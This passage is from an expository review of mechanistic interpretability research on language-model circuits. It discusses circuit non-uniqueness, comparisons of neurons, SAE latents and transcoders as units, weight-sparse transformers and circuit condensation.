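The strictly shared edges score very differently under the two rules described earlier. In the largest model, they recover only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy under the strict rule, which keeps just those edges. Under the lenient rule, which keeps every outgoing edge of the same source nodes, their accuracy is about 97%.

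A researcher who used only the lenient rule would therefore conclude that all conditions have the same nearly complete circuit. Under the strict rule, the shared part is incomplete, and each search completes it with different edges. Unless the researcher also tests those edges on the other conditions, their differences will look like specialisation.

#### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

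As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two routes to an answer. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or use a memorised table. Ablation confirmed in six models that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. The same analysis found an overlap of 0.21 between circuits for the two routes, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one route. Edges specific to one route did not help with the other.

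They also repeated the main experiment on subject-verb agreement. Edges specific to one band helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own. Only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage for a circuit's own band, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points.

A further test swapped activations between prompts just before the model's prediction. The output followed the swapped activation equally well whether the two prompts came from the same band or different bands. This is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it seems, because an activation that late in the network may already contain the answer, in which case two different computations could have passed the test.

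The results are good evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words. They don't show that the circuits are fully interchangeable, since the circuits for common words lost a lot of accuracy on rare words in the largest model. The researchers attribute this loss to circuit size. Their circuits also keep or remove an edge at all token positions together, so they wouldn't show whether two frequency bands use the same edge at different positions.

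### Is the redundancy in the model?

A search may find different circuits because the model itself has several routes to the same answer, as GPT-2 small does with its backup name-movers. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this possible but unproven. Their results directly support two other explanations, that the search is noisy and that several circuits can pass the test.

The evidence so far suggests that the different circuits found for a behaviour are not independent routes to it. If two circuits were independent, removing one would leave the behaviour intact, and removing both would end it. On the name task, removing the first circuit that Chen, Jin and colleagues found reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. In the Pythia models, removing any one of the 75 circuits left accuracy at 0.44% or lower.

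This is expected if the criterion is monotone, because every circuit that works must then contain at least one unit from every set whose removal breaks the behaviour. Two circuits that are both sufficient and complete must therefore overlap, since removing either one breaks the behaviour. The few edges they share may matter more than the thousand they don't. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits for the name task fit this description.

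Real scores are not monotone, so it is also possible that B works alone but fails in the damaged model because the remaining edges interfere with it. Restoring the 96 shared edges to the damaged model would help decide between the two explanations.

Chen, Jin and colleagues claim that their alternative circuits, unlike backups, are all active when the model runs normally. This is a stronger claim than redundancy, and running each circuit with everything else set to zero cannot establish it. They would have to show that each circuit contributes to the answer on ordinary prompts, with the others in place.

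### A family of circuits as the explanation

Another response is to accept the variety and look for the whole family of circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest that a search should return a probability distribution over circuits, with a set of bootstrapped circuits as a first approximation. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the runs.

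Voting on each component separately can fail when components are interchangeable. Suppose half of the runs on the three-latent example return {a, c} and the other half return {b, c}. Latent c appears in every run, but a and b each appear in only half, so neither has a majority. The vote returns {c}, which scores 0.4, below the 0.7 threshold that every circuit in the family meets. Certified circuits have the same weakness. A useful description of the family would be "c, together with a or b", which requires recording which components can replace each other.

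Anyone who proposes a family of circuits also has to show that it reflects the model rather than the search method. The search has to be repeated with different orders and random starting points as well as resampled prompts, because a search with a fixed order can miss the same alternatives every time. The family should then predict the effects of new ablations better than any one of its members does.

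Méloux and colleagues discuss two further options. One is to tighten the criteria, for example by requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to include a causal justification for each omission. A researcher could test whether this solves the problem by applying the stricter criteria to the XOR network, where the remaining explanations can be counted.

The other is to give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation serve its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the model. The rival circuits must then be equally useful for that purpose. On the name task, removing either of the two circuits disables the behaviour, so either would do for someone who only wants to disable it. Someone who wants to predict which new prompts GPT-2 will get wrong would need to know whether the two circuits fail on the same prompts as the model, and perfect scores on prompts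 the model gets right don't show this.

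## How the choice of unit changes a circuit's size and specificity

In Gemma-2 2B, an open language model, a typical circuit for a short task has about 23 units if the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, 226 if they are SAE latents, and 2,242 if they are neurons. Circuit size alone isn't enough to choose the best description, because a head is a much bigger unit than a neuron. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared these kinds of unit on consistency (whether the same units matter on different examples of a task) and specificity (whether those units matter more to that task than to others).

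### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani used five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, the name task, answering questions about the colours of objects in a passage, answering easy school science questions, and answering hard ones. They scored every unit with integrated gradients on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of the example circuits.

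They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If every example relied on different units, no unit would appear in half of the circuits and reuse would be zero.

For specificity, they set a whole task circuit to zero and recorded the lost accuracy. If $\Delta_A(B)$ is the number of percentage points that task $A$ loses without the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

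$$\Delta_A(A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A(B).$$

A gap of zero means that a task suffers as much from losing another task's circuit as from losing its own.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
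| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

RelP (relevance patching) is another gradient-based score. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific, and the reverse is true of neuron circuits. Replacing units with their average values instead of zero gave the same pattern.

#### Why large units recur everywhere

In Gemma-2 2B, the result for heads and MLP blocks is almost inevitable. The model has 234 such components, so the top 10% is about 24 of them. For addition, nearly all of these are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Setting almost all 26 to zero would ruin performance on any task, and the circuits for the other tasks contain most of the same blocks. Too few MLP blocks remain to build a random control with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, so it is hard to say how much of the damage is due to the choice of blocks.

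The Llama and Qwen models provide better evidence. Their circuits contain more heads than MLP blocks, yet the average gap is still between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks share from those in only one task's circuit. For most tasks, ablating the components exclusive to a task hurt performance on the other tasks about as much as on that task, or more. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so a circuit of large units can be specific.

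They suggest that the shared parts may be real general-purpose machinery, and that reusing it might help a model to generalise. In Llama-3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. The MLP blocks may store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use, but this is a guess because the researchers did not analyse them. One of the heads attended mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text, as heads commonly do when no other token is relevant to them. The other two attended to the relevant words in every task.

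An overlap between two circuits is informative only if it is larger than the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. Earlier work found that the name circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. That may be right, but the circuits for addition and science questions also share many components.

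The scoring method can affect which units end up in a circuit more than the task does. The circuits that integrated gradients and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. One reason is that integrated gradients favours MLP blocks much more than RelP does.

#### Why small units vary from example to example

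The name task illustrates why neurons and latents recur so little. Li and Subramani found 256 SAE latents in Gemma-2 2B that were in at least half of the example circuits for this task. Setting them to zero left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top latents instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, making it more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between prompts.

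An attention head can copy any name, so it can be useful on every prompt, whereas a latent that represents "Mary" is useful only when Mary is in the sentence. A fixed set of latents is therefore a poor description of a task whose content changes from prompt to prompt, even if the model always follows the same procedure.

On all six tasks, latent circuits in Gemma-2 2B behaved much like neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17% for latents and 9% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. Ablating a task's own circuit removed 28% more of the task's original accuracy than ablating another task's circuit did, compared with 30% for neurons. Using SAEs with four times as many latents did not increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

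The experiments cover only short answers and models of up to four billion parameters, and the researchers tested latents in just one model. The comparison doesn't include cross-layer transcoders.

### The case for neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early because they had compared latents with the coordinates of an MLP's output instead of with its neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which creates pressure during training for individual neurons to have a meaning. No such pressure applies to the output coordinates, which mix thousands of neurons.

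Circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. This may explain part of the large advantage Marks and colleagues reported for SAE latents.

Neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than latent circuits when the researchers ranked units by integrated gradients. Ranking them by RelP instead closed this gap. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies a unit's change in activation by a gradient, but it treats part of each nonlinear step as a constant. For example, Llama's MLPs use the function $\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ constant at its current value.

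At $x = -1.28$, the function $x\sigma(x)$ has a value of about −0.28 but a slope of zero, so an ordinary gradient estimate predicts no change from setting $x$ to 0. RelP freezes $\sigma(x)$ at 0.22 and correctly estimates the contribution of $x$ as $-1.28 \times 0.22 \approx -0.28$. It also freezes attention patterns and normalisation scales, and it needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study.

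With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task, matching SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. These circuits were tested in the original model, so the frozen steps affected only the ranking. Neurons also don't need error nodes, because they are part of the model.

The graph is large even though the set of neurons is small. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

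The two studies looked at very different numbers of neurons, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the low reuse that Li and Subramani found. The smallest example circuits that Li and Subramani tested contained 1% of all neurons, or more than 2,000. Most of those could vary from prompt to prompt while a few hundred important ones stay the same. The agreement prompts also follow four fixed templates, which makes a stable circuit more likely.

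#### A two-step question

The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder method had produced a circuit for this kind of question in another model, with separate latents for Texas and for naming a capital.

In Llama, 257 neurons passed the threshold for the circuit. The researchers used automatically written descriptions to pick out 23 of them and sort these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, when the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

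The steering results are good evidence that these 23 neurons have the roles their descriptions suggest. But the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 neurons in the circuit remain unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that neuron circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

#### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors point in nearly the same directions as one neuron's input and output weights, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a small part of most dictionaries, but they were active so often that they typically accounted for around half of all latent activity in late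 layers.

They also tested whether the other latents describe the model's computation. One test compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output of an MLP responds to a small change in each input. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining latents.

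In another test, they trained the same transcoder from two random starting points and counted the latents that appeared both times. With 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared, and 78% of those were neuron features. In the widest transcoder, with a million latents, 22,000 reappeared, but only 48% were neuron features. The other 11,500 or so matched no single neuron and made up only about 3% of the activity.

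The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3.1 8B gives more direct evidence. Other researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents that matched these neurons, and removing the latents' contributions cut accuracy from 94% to 31%.

Neuron features are more common in some transcoders than in others. In the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for the seed comparison, neuron features supplied only 13% to 25% of the activity in the layer studied. The Jacobian test also covers only very small changes, whereas ablating a latent is usually a large change. Still, the findings are a reason to include neurons as a baseline whenever someone proposes a circuit of latents.

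### The case for latents

Much of the evidence for latents comes from the same studies. A neuron is easiest to interpret when it is strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easily the texts that activate different units can be told apart. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder latents on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range. Across that range, the texts that activated a neuron formed several separate groups of related texts, as expected of a polysemantic unit. Earlier automated ratings also favoured learned latents over neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say that their results explain this gap but do not eliminate it.

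Latents also represent narrow concepts better than neurons do. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best latent and the best neuron for detecting each phrase, then checked whether the text that most activated each unit contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for latents and almost none for neurons. There are far more common phrases than neurons in a layer, so most phrases cannot have a neuron of their own.

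A latent can clarify what several neurons do together. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 become active, but each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has latents specific to red that combine two to four neurons, so a circuit could list one of these latents instead of three ambiguous neurons.

Early layers contain few neuron features, possibly because their neurons are more polysemantic. A comparison based on late layers may therefore overstate how well neurons work as units elsewhere in the network.

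#### Are latent circuits really ten times smaller?

The sizes at the start of this section suggest that circuits made of latents are about ten times smaller than circuits made of neurons. Li and Subramani found that ablating circuits of 226 latents had about the same effect as ablating circuits of 2,242 neurons, and that the two kinds of circuit were about equally specific. This held even though the SAEs left up to 53% of the variance unexplained and the ablation did not change the error terms.

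Much of the difference in size between neuron and latent circuits comes from the selection rule. Li and Subramani kept 10% of all 239,616 neurons in the model, or about 24,000 per example. For latents, they kept 10% of only those whose activation differed between the clean and contrast prompts, or about 1,100 to 3,100 per example. The latent circuits therefore started out roughly 8 to 22 times smaller. A fairer comparison would be between the smallest circuits of each kind that have the same effect.

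A latent is also a bigger unit than a neuron in this experiment. The latents come from SAEs on the residual stream, so each one can combine contributions from every earlier head and MLP. Ablating a latent removes all those contributions at once, whereas ablating a neuron removes one contribution from one layer.

### A language model with known units

Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model, so studying one can't directly test whether SAEs or transcoders find them. Korznikov and colleagues built their sparse language model, a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories, partly to make such a test possible. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active on any token, so the MLP's output is always a sum of eight known vectors.

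Limiting the number of active neurons made them much easier to interpret. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o mini wrote a description based on texts that activated the neuron, then used the description to predict which of 20 other texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was only 66.7% for an ordinary model with equally wide MLPs, so most of the gain came from the limit on active neurons. The median circuit needed only 12 neurons to recover at least 95% of the target word's probability.

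They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, exactly like the real MLP. For each true neuron, the researchers found the most similar latent and averaged these similarities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j),$$

where $u_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds to the residual stream and $r_j$ is the vector that latent $j$ adds.

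| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Similarity to the true output vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |

The SAE receives the MLP output that it has to reconstruct, and the true vectors would be a perfect dictionary for it. The transcoder receives only the MLP's input and has to learn the whole computation, which seems harder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this constraint helps the transcoder, because an SAE can reconstruct an output well using vectors that the model doesn't have.

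The transcoder was still closer to the true vectors in every case when they trained both methods with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. They ran these tests to check whether the transcoder had done better only because it had the same structure as the MLP.

However, a similarity of 0.709 is far from full recovery. It corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and the SAE's 0.465 corresponds to 62 degrees. In a space of this size, 8,192 random directions would score roughly 0.24. The average may combine some neurons that the transcoder found almost exactly with others that it missed. Still, recovery was incomplete even though the method had the right number of latents, the right sparsity and a small model to describe, all of which researchers usually lack. A circuit of latents in an ordinary model could therefore be faithful and minimal without consisting of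 the model's own units.

#### How neurons become polysemantic

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. On average, most of the activity associated with a sparse neuron was in about 20 neurons of the smaller MLP, and each of those drew on about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron in the smaller MLP combined body parts, verbs after "they", time expressions and the words "again" and "in".

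This supports the superposition hypothesis, but it does not show how much superposition a large model has. The imitation had an eighth as many neurons as the original and was trained only to copy the original's output. The late-layer neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied may be much less mixed.

### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to change the model so that its own units form small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set almost all the weights in each matrix to zero, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

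"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted code equally well overall. It tested both on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a trained mask selected the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss with everything else set to its average value. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing these circuits severely damaged performance.

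Part of this reduction comes from measuring size by the number of connections, meaning non-zero weights between nodes. A circuit with the same number of nodes will have far fewer connections in a model whose weights are nearly all zero. But having fewer connections also makes the computation easier for a person to follow.

#### Two circuits in full

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for the researchers to explain completely. The first MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

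In another task, the model must close a list with either one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is above a threshold. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake. The researchers also got it to add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These successful predictions are stronger evidence for the explanation than a faithfulness score, because they concern new inputs and the full model.

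#### The cost

These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its predictions and its circuits, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Some units in the circuits for harder tasks were still polysemantic.

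A sparse model's circuit is direct evidence only about that model. To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the existing model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar experiment on ending a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect. The two models therefore seem to represent some of the same information, but the experiments don't show that they process it in the same way.

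### Concentrating one behaviour in an existing model

Circuit Condensation, which Senthil Kumar used to test whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes, makes a smaller change. It concentrates one behaviour at a time in an existing model by alternately removing connections and training a small add-on to the weights. Each round first tries removing the lowest-ranked 30% of the remaining connections. The method keeps the result if accuracy has fallen by no more than five percentage points and perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) has risen by no more than 5% on other text. Otherwise, it goes back and tries a smaller cut.

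Senthil Kumar tested this on four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one integrated gradients found in the unchanged model at similar accuracy, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the add-on, the same procedure gave circuits 7.4 times larger, so nearly all of the reduction came from changing the weights rather than from better searching.

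The method did not always help. For completing Python documentation in the smallest Qwen model, it kept 1,877 connections, while the ordinary search needed 798.

#### Checking minimality exactly

Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 connections, so Senthil Kumar could test every subset. Eleven contained no smaller circuit that met the accuracy requirement, which makes them subset-minimal. Most of the others had one to three unnecessary connections, although one had 12 connections when 3 were enough. These tests do not rule out a smaller circuit made of connections that the search had already removed.

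Small circuits also made it possible to test connections in pairs. Every circuit tested this way had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects, so individual scores would not fully describe how even a three-connection circuit works.

#### Does the altered model still explain the original?

The altered models usually gave the same answers as the originals, but the evidence about their internal computation is mixed.

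The training evidently selects part of the original mechanism instead of building an unrelated one, since most of the connections that remain were already important before it. Senthil Kumar also found circuits in the unchanged models with the usual gradient ranking, and these contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's connections, compared with 8% for random sets of the same size. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It kept all three main name-movers but dropped three of the eight backup name-movers.

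But the training also changes how that part behaves. In the account by Wang and colleagues, certain heads send the name-movers a signal about which name to avoid. If so, swapping this signal between two prompts should reverse the answer. It did in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the original GPT-2. Wang and colleagues wrote their explanation for GPT-2, but it fits the altered model better. Someone who studied only the condensed circuit would conclude that GPT-2's mechanism is simpler than it is.

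Counting connections also misses any complexity that has moved elsewhere. The add-on changes the computations inside the remaining heads and MLPs, but the circuit's size includes neither the add-on nor those computations. The add-on also raised perplexity on a separate collection of text by a median of 9%.

A condensed circuit is therefore most useful as a hypothesis about the original model. It reduces thousands of connections to a few that a researcher can test in the original weights.
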